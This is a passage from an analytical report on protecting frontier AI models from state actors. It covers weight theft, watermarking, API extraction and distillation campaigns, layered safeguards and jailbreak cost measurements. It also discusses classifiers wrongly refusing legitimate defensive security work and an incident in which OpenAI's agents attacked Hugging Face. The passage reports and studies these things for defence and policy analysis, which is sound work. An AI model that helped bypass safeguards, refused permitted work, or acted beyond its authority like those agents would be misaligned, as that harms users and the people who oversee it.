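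A leak of 0.03 bits per token is almost useless for stealing weights. With 200,000 accounts each receiving ten pages of text a day, a thief would need about 67 years to extract the trillion-weight model from the illustrative example, even after compressing it 16-fold. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 30 answers of the length used in the test, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from a less guarded server would need only that key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent the theft of small secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, describes stopping even single-bit leaks as "likely futile". Egress limits and output checks therefore protect the weights only if the developer keeps the keys somewhere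 else.

### Making the weights harder to steal

Brown and colleagues also gave a small model extra training to make its weights less regular and so harder to compress. The weights became 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would lengthen a 10-day theft to 11 days at best. That delay seems too short to justify retraining a frontier model.

Another idea is to keep changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. But an attacker who knows about the defence can convert the pieces back to a common form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of a model and restored its usefulness with a few dozen steps of training. Recovering a whole model at once proved much harder, so the defence might still delay a thief, but nobody should count on it against a state with good AI researchers.

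### Watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden signature in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy and work out where it came from, but it does not prevent theft. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to earlier neural networks, whose makers wanted to prove ownership.

Brown and colleagues put a 128-bit mark in one layer of a model, enough to record the time and the server the copy came from. Adding it took a tenth of a second. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens and could still read the mark without errors. They consider this the most attractive of their three defences because it worked and needed few resources.

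The test was gentle, using less than 1/800 of the billion tokens used in the researchers' own method of repairing a compressed model, and it did not check whether someone could remove the mark on purpose. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), which promotes a rival scheme, judges that earlier marks stand up poorly to further training, compression and collusion, in which someone compares several marked copies to find the differences. Collusion is a particular concern if each server's copy carries its own mark, because an intruder who reaches two servers can compare their copies.

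To read a mark in the weights, the developer also needs the stolen file. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark that appears in the text a stolen model writes, so the developer would need only the text. After 1,000 steps of further training, the method still recognised 60.4 to 65.5 per cent of the marked text. Either kind of mark could help a developer trace a model that someone had leaked online or sold, and find the server that needed fixing. But if a foreign intelligence service ran the model on isolated computers for its own analysts, the developer would have neither weights nor text to examine.

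## Copying a model through its ordinary interface

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions through the API, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Encryption and egress limits do little against this, because the developer sends the answers out deliberately.

An attacker can copy a model through its ordinary interface in two ways. Extraction means calculating some of the model's actual weights from its answers. Distillation means training a different model on those answers, so that the copy has its own weights but some of the same abilities. Extraction has only worked on simple models and small parts of large ones. Distillation works on the largest models, and the US government accuses Chinese companies of doing it.

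### Calculating weights from answers

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from commercial prediction services run by Amazon and a smaller company, BigML. Some of these models used logistic regression, a simple method that turns a list of inputs x into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b

The customer chose the inputs, and the service returned a probability. Each query therefore gave an equation in which only the model's weights and one constant were unknown, so n + 1 well-chosen queries were enough to copy a model with n weights. Copying one model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and about 70 seconds, and cost about seven cents at Amazon's prices. A service can make this much harder by returning only "yes" or "no" instead of a probability.

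A large language model has many layers of calculation between question and answer, and nobody has published a practical way to work back through all of them. But in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. This layer takes a list of internal numbers, h, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to give every possible next token a score:

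z = W × h

Babbage scored about 50,000 possible tokens using only 2,048 internal numbers, so once the researchers had collected 2,048 sufficiently different lists of scores, every further list was a mixture of the earlier ones. This revealed the model's internal width, which OpenAI had not published, and the table W, up to a change of coordinates. They estimated that extracting the same layer from the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

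The attack combined two API features, one that showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and one that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces so that customers could no longer combine the features in this way. The change also affected researchers who had used the combination to measure a model's confidence in particular words, and who could no longer do so.

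Even without the fix, the thief would have obtained only a small fraction of a frontier model's weights. If a model with a trillion weights had 10,000 internal numbers and 200,000 possible tokens, its last layer would contain two billion weights, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation began as a way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The original model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Suppose both have to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is".

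| Next word | Teacher's probability (p) | Student's probability (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which adds up the following over all possible words:

L = −Σ p × ln(q)

Here the loss is 0.74. It reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

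A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the teacher picked, so the loss is −ln(q) for that word alone. But if the customer asks 100 times and gets Canberra 90 times, Sydney 8 times and Melbourne twice, the average loss is again 0.74. Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't stop distillation, as it does the extraction attacks above, but only means that the distiller needs more answers. For longer answers, the student's loss is the sum of the losses on each token.

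A model's reasoning traces are more useful to a distiller than its answers alone. If the teacher answers "408" to "What is 17 × 24?", the student may memorise the number. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, the student can learn a method that works on other numbers. The distiller can also check the final answers and discard any trace whose answer is wrong.

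Training on a small amount of one model's written reasoning can considerably improve another model. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained another Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model. The trained model scored 72.6 per cent on the same competition, compared with 47 per cent for one that started from the same weights but learned by trial and error without R1's examples. The Alibaba models had 32 billion weights and were already capable before this training, so these results don't show that a beginner could build a frontier model from someone else's answers.

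### The accusations of 2026

In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, according to The News. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of developing code to collect answers automatically for distillation.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

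| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other answers; rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding; using tools and computers; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding; coordinating tools |

A rival can use a model for more than generating text to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, and such scores can guide another model as it learns by trial and error. Anthropic also reports that when it launched a new model, MiniMax's campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

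Anthropic attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's product plans. This is stronger evidence than similarity between the models' answers, but Anthropic did not publish the records outsiders would need to check it.

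A campaign on this scale is cheap, and the buyers needed no zero-days or spies. Assuming each of the 16 million exchanges involved 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the total would be $720,000 at Claude Sonnet's usual prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That is within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation, and shared subscriptions could have made the real bill much smaller.

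In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI models. He said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which disguise who is asking, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. He did not name any companies (Defense One, 2026). He promised that the government would share information with American developers and help them coordinate their defences (Eadicicco, 2026).

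On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American government's cyber defence agency) named six Chinese companies in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it.

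According to the three agencies, the companies bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that forward requests to American models and hide the customer's location. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, anyone can now download a model trained partly on data from one whose weights Anthropic keeps secret.

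Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its predecessor V3. But the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1, although the agencies may also have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic reported, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates or lists.

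### How much does distillation contribute?

After the April memo, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American claims groundless and a smear on China's AI industry, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that its training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but said that it had not deliberately added such answers at the training stage in question. This could explain some resemblance between the models, but not the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic describes.

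Another objection is that American developers are hypocritical to complain. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but accepts that the charge of hypocrisy needs an answer. The complaint against the Chinese companies is therefore mainly about false accounts and broken terms of service. But whether the copying was fair makes little difference to a government worried about military uses.

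The more important disagreement is about how much the copying helped. The three agencies claim that distillation is the core of the accused companies' development strategy, and cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. The scale shows that these companies found the answers useful, but not that they needed them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which was written before the advisory and also favours penalties, concedes that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any company's work, and that the debate had relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. Those companies compete with the accused, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

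Developers add this kind of data late in training, when far smaller amounts can matter, as the experiment with 1,000 questions showed. The 16 million exchanges could therefore matter even though, at 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek's own set of 800,000 examples is a better comparison. Moonshot's exchanges with Claude were more than four times as numerous and MiniMax's more than 16 times, while DeepSeek's came to less than a fifth. On Anthropic's numbers, Claude could have contributed a lot to MiniMax's models and probably much less to DeepSeek's, unless DeepSeek made heavier use of accounts that Anthropic missed. DeepSeek may also have relied more on other companies' models.

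Copies can also look better than they are. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the copies' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the copies had hardly caught up on tasks that the training answers did not cover. Distillation has improved since, mostly thanks to reasoning traces. Still, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote of the recent campaigns that foreign actors cannot replicate the full capabilities of the American models this way.

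No public, independent estimate separates the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own research. Distillation probably saves a capable developer months of work and a good deal of money in the areas it targets. The developer still needs a strong model to start from and chips to train it. It also has to collect new answers when the teacher model improves, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once. China, which has several capable developers, can therefore gain much more from distillation than a state with none.

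The copy may also be less safe. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because a student trained on coding answers, for example, gets no training in refusing dangerous requests. The company that trains the student can add its own safeguards, but the teacher's developer has no say in whether it does.

### Defences and their price

Any answer that is useful to a customer is also useful for training another model. A developer therefore has to identify which customers are distilling its model or make its answers less useful to everyone.

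#### Regional blocks and identity checks

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Transfer stations exist largely to get around such blocks. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The block still adds expense and inconvenience, but it also shuts out honest Chinese developers. Those who use a reseller must let an unaccountable middleman see everything they send.

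Identity checks make each false account more expensive. OpenAI began asking some API customers for government identification in 2025, and the NSA, CISA and FBI want closer monitoring of accounts across the industry. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it found distillers exploited most often. People applying for these accounts may have no company registration or official email address to show.

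A reseller can respond to identity checks by paying real people to open accounts. If each person charged $50, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $1 million, which is a serious expense for a small reseller but not for a state. If ten million honest customers each took five minutes to complete the check, they would spend a total of more than 800,000 hours on it. Some would also have good reason not to give an AI company a copy of their passport.

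#### Rate limits and detection

Per-account usage limits don't stop a distiller who has enough accounts. The campaigns Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. To hold a network of 20,000 accounts to a million exchanges a month, a developer would have to limit each account to fewer than two requests a day, which is too few for paying customers.

Developers therefore look for accounts that act together. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other warning signs, including activity around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately. To avoid detection, distillers can spread requests over several providers, vary the wording and add pauses. Developers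 could spot more of this by comparing records, but they have shared little so far, partly because their lawyers worry about competition law.

Some honest customers also show these warning signs. A company may leave a coding agent running all night, and a researcher testing a model's reasoning may send it thousands of similar questions. Suppose that 24,000 of a service's ten million accounts are fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 0.5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 50,000 honest ones, so about 70 per cent of the flagged accounts will belong to honest customers. These rates are invented, but any detector has this problem when honest customers vastly outnumber distillers. Closing every flagged account would be unfair, and investigating each one by hand would take a large staff.

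#### Hiding the reasoning

Withholding the reasoning trace removes the most valuable training material without requiring the developer to identify who is copying the model. But sealed reasoning has the flaws described earlier, and a copier can more simply ask the model to write new reasoning for an answer it has already given. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning can be useful for training even if it differs from the model's original reasoning.

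Hiding a model's reasoning takes away one way for honest customers to find out why an answer is wrong. When Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries in 2025, software developers complained that they could no longer trace their programs' mistakes. Outside safety researchers lose more, because they study the full reasoning for signs that a model is pursuing something other than its task.

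#### Altering the answers

The most aggressive defence is to give suspected distillers worse training data. Help Net Security reports that the three agencies suggest limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the style of answers or sending requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. A distiller who doesn't notice wastes time and money training on poor data.

But the agencies report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. A distiller can send the same question through several accounts and compare the answers, which an ordinary customer with one account cannot do. Secret changes may therefore do more harm to honest customers flagged by mistake, who would be paying full price for a weaker model, than to distillers. It would be fairer to slow suspicious accounts openly and save secret changes for confirmed cases, although distillers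 would then know that they need a new account.

The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs. It was originally designed to hide whether any one person's record was in a dataset. Hiding a general ability is much harder, because customers are paying for that ability, and enough noise to hide it from a distiller would probably spoil the answers for everyone else.

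Altered answers could also mislead people who test models for dangerous abilities. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which should work for evaluators the developer already knows. But an independent researcher with an ordinary account would get no warning, and might report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the developer had only blocked it on that account.

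## Safeguards on models offered as a service

Distillers mostly want answers that the developer gives to everyone, but a state that wants help with an attack needs answers that the developer withholds. The developer protects these with four layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs, called classifiers, check each conversation for forbidden content. Software and staff monitor how accounts behave over time, and only vetted customers get access to the riskiest abilities.

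### What each layer can catch

In refusal training, the developer gives the model many harmful and harmless requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones and helping with the rest. This adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. But the model has only the conversation as evidence, so it cannot check whether someone who claims to be testing their employer's network really works there. The training also covers only a sample of the ways a request can be worded.

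Developers now use automated attackers to find wordings that get past a model's refusals, and train the model to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports test results for Astra, a model released in September 2026. Without its other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, compared with 59.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biological requests, the refusal rate rose from 10.3 to 98.2 per cent. The comparison favours Astra, because the attacking programs had written these prompts to break earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the improvement cannot all be due to memorisation.

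A failure rate of 8.5 per cent is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, eight would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, when one attempt fails, similar ones tend to fail too, and a long run of attempts may trigger the other layers of defence.

Anthropic's first classifiers checked questions and answers separately, and attackers learned to make each look harmless alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that reads them together. It works in stages:

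1. For every token, the model computes thousands of internal numbers, h. A small program called a probe multiplies them by learned weights, w, adds a constant, b, and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). This is very cheap because the model has to compute h anyway.
2. The system averages the results over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not raise an alarm.
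3. If the exchange still looks suspicious, a separate language model reads it too. The system blocks the exchange if their combined score is too high.

The first check can be overcautious, since a false alarm only triggers a second check. In an earlier version, a small language model did the first check at about a third of the cost of the larger model, and passed about a tenth of the traffic to the larger model. The total cost was therefore about 43 per cent (1/3 + 1/10) of the cost of running the larger model on everything.

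Classifiers cover only the subjects their developer chose. Anthropic built these classifiers to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not block a request for help breaking into a bank. They also check one conversation at a time, so they may miss a user who combines harmless-looking steps from several sessions or accounts. OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat model.

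Account monitoring is meant to catch such combinations. When OpenAI finds a suspicious pattern, it can review the account, make the model refuse more of the user's requests, or close the account. But a pattern often appears only after several requests, and the model may have answered some of them by then. A state can also spread its work over false accounts, resellers and rival AI companies, so that no single company sees all of it.

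Access tiers avoid some of this guesswork because the provider checks who the customer is before unlocking an ability. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that gives vetted researchers specialised models for finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic lets anyone use Claude Fable 5, but its classifiers pass cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Vetting fails if a spy sets up a convincing front company or takes over a real company's account.

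### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The most worrying jailbreaks are universal ones, which work on most harmful requests in a subject without being redesigned for each. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The earlier model took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects.

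The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Resistance varied widely between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, the institute's Xander Davies said that finding a jailbreak took about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others.

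Developers also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Classifier system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
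|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Checked together by one classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Checked together in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. If checking questions and answers together had made no difference, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The third row is stronger evidence, since the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 5 per cent. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

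The final version uses the probes described above. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. That much testing is roughly a year's work for one person. A ten-person OC3 team could match it in about a month, and a 100-person OC4 operation in just over two working days. This comparison doesn't account for skill, but the result is little evidence of how the system would hold up against a state.

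Some jailbreaks also make a model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that got past Anthropic's older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent in one case and 32.3 per cent in the other. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. This loss of accuracy protects the public too, since a spy gains little from a model whose answers are too poor to use. But the loss varies between attacks, and a patient attacker can look for one that reduces accuracy less.

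The 40-fold improvement doesn't seem to have continued at the same pace in 2026. According to The Decoder, the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. These times are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because hacking is harder to police than biological weapons when much of it resembles legitimate work. In February 2026, the institute also published an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems".

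FAR.AI, an American non-profit, measures how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports several hundred thousand automated attempts against four models in July. A universal jailbreak, an attack that works across every subject, cost $58 to develop against xAI's Grok 4.5, and an attack that worked only on hacking requests cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

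FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with the institute's, because OpenAI had fixed the attacks the institute reported and FAR.AI used a set of known techniques to imitate an attacker making little effort. FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of successful attacks tenfold for some models. Even if the $14,000 figure is accurate, it would put the best-defended models slightly beyond RAND's OC2 budget and well within the $1 million of OC3. A state that needs only an ability all four models have could use the one with the weakest safeguards.

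Astra's results are better, though they come from OpenAI. Four private testing firms, which could see which layer had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has taken measures against them. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this type.

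### GTG-1002

The main public case of misuse attributed to a state is the hacking campaign of September 2025, which Anthropic disclosed that November. Anthropic said that a group it called GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made only four to six important decisions in each attack.

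The operators posed as security professionals doing authorised tests, and no single request showed the whole operation, so there was little to trigger the refusals Claude had been trained to give. The classifiers Anthropic had described publicly by then covered weapons, not hacking.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It closed the accounts, told the affected organisations and informed the authorities. Account-level safeguards caught the group, but apparently only after it had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then expanded its monitoring and developed new classifiers for hacking.

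Many security researchers complained that they could check almost none of this. The report named no victims and gave no evidence for its attribution. It also left out indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which other companies could have used to search their own systems for the same intruders. Anthropic had to correct its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

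Anthropic has reasons to withhold some of this, because naming victims could harm them and describing the detection methods would help the next group avoid them. But it could publish indicators without revealing who was attacked. The campaign probably happened, since it was embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that its product had helped spies, although the report also promoted Claude as a tool for defenders. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is less trustworthy, because it depends on how Anthropic divided the work into parts, and nobody outside the company could repeat the count.

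### What the safeguards cost

The computing needed to run safeguards used to be a serious expense. Anthropic's first classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Checking questions and answers together cost about 50 per cent more than those classifiers, but the final version by Cunningham and colleagues costs about a fortieth as much as that combined check. These figures imply an overhead of roughly 1 per cent (23.7 × 1.5 / 40), though the systems guarded different models.

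Other checks can cost more. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that monitoring Astra for actions its user did not ask for has a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in older A100 chips, on automated searches for jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million.

Much of the work still needs people. Anthropic vets customers by hand before exempting them from its classifiers, rewards people who report jailbreaks, and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. OpenAI reviews some suspicious accounts manually and has a team on call day and night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, and a service with hundreds of millions of users would need more than one on duty at a time.

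#### Wrong refusals

Classifiers now rarely refuse harmless requests in ordinary traffic. The first versions refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations, while the newest flags 0.05 per cent of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Some of those flags are presumably correct.

But this average can hide a heavy burden on a few professions. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 comes from people doing sensitive but legitimate security work. If all the flags fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that the system interrupted half of their exchanges.

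Tests on sensitive subjects suggest that this burden can grow as safeguards get stricter. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it considered dangerous, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. That seems a reasonable trade if the dangerous answers could help someone make a weapon, but biologists whose harmless requests are refused see only the drawback.

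The conflict is sharper in cyber security because defenders need to do some of what attackers do. For example, they decide which flaws to fix first by writing small programs that test whether a flaw can be exploited. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks in OpenAI's tests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its safeguards would create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends and may interrupt work unrelated to security. It gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities first, so most defenders had to wait.

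### When Hugging Face needed help

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These safeguards blocked the company's requests to proprietary models when it tried to make sense of tens of thousands of automated actions, Business Standard reported. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Two months later, American agencies accused Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, and five other Chinese companies of distillation.

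The refusals occur because records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and code. A victim who asks what this material does may send much the same text as someone who wants to reuse it, and the model and its classifiers cannot identify the sender as the victim.

Hugging Face did get its analysis, so in this case the safeguards only delayed the work and led the company to use a Chinese competitor's model. A smaller company without staff who could set up GLM-5.2 might not have had that option.

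Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage if attackers can use other capable models. This is a good argument against refusing to explain an attack log, since anyone can use GLM-5.2 to do that. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the best closed models have. If Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws that open models can't, withholding that ability from unknown customers gives defenders time to find and fix the flaws first.

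#### Would vetted access have solved it?

Developers can reply that Hugging Face used the wrong type of access. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it baffling that the company apparently relied on the standard commercial version of Claude when it could have applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some blocks for vetted defenders. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that companies should control who gets which abilities rather than remove the safeguards.

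For customers who are already enrolled, the tiers make a large difference. OpenAI's figures for Astra show what Daybreak Blue changes:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Authorised test attacks | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

With Blue, Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. In a separate test, it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, which suggests that the tier does not simply switch the safeguards off. None of these tests measures help in reconstructing a real attack, which is what Hugging Face needed. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol could still refuse some requests from Blue customers.

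Timing is a bigger problem. A company that has just discovered an intruder needs help within hours, but vetting takes longer, and Hugging Face had not enrolled beforehand. OpenAI announced on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, that it had enrolled the company. Most victims could not expect a response even that fast, because OpenAI's own agents had caused this breach, which gave OpenAI every reason to hurry.

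Many defenders may never enrol. A hospital or small software firm might not know the programmes exist, and a volunteer who maintains free software may have no organisation to vouch for them. OpenAI also restricts access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. This makes sense if the aim is to keep foreign states out, but it leaves honest defenders in those places to rely on open models.

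Every customer admitted gives spies another possible way in. If a programme had 1,000 members and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of its account, about ten would lose control of theirs each year. OpenAI requires individual Blue users to turn on stronger account security and continues to monitor them. Monitoring limits how long a thief can use a stolen account and what for, but GTG-1002 showed that an operation can do damage before monitoring catches it.

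Vetted access therefore solves the problem for large, well-prepared defenders but does much less for everyone else. Developers could narrow the gap by enrolling the firms that companies call after an attack, so that a victim doesn't have to qualify in the middle of a crisis. They could also stop blocking work that mostly helps defenders. Anthropic has started to do this with Claude Opus 5. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the model will look for flaws in source code for any customer, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software ships. A company that wants to check a supplier's program without its source code therefore still needs to be vetted. Mowshowitz reports that classifiers interrupted 5 per cent of one benchmark, down from 42 per cent, with little change in resistance to attack.

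## Safeguards and locks after the weights have left

A state that has stolen a model's weights can run the model on its own computers without the classifiers that surround the hosted version. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper on testing open-weight models, similarly points out that access rules cannot bind people who already have the weights. The only safeguards left are the ones the developer trained into the model.

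A thief can attack a stolen model's built-in safeguards for as long as it likes. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others. If a developer closes an account after 50 attempts, the account's user has about a 5 per cent chance of success. A thief running the model on its own machines can make 10,000 attempts unobserved, and is almost certain to succeed. It may not even need a jailbreak, because it can retrain the model to stop refusing.

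Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in the same position as someone who has stolen a model's weights, so most of the evidence about what happens after a theft comes from research on open-weight models.

### Removing refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and whoever holds the weights can adjust them again. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of doing this on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It scored the results from 0 to 1 by whether a model answered harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. It counted only altered models that kept at least 90 per cent of their original score on a general exam.

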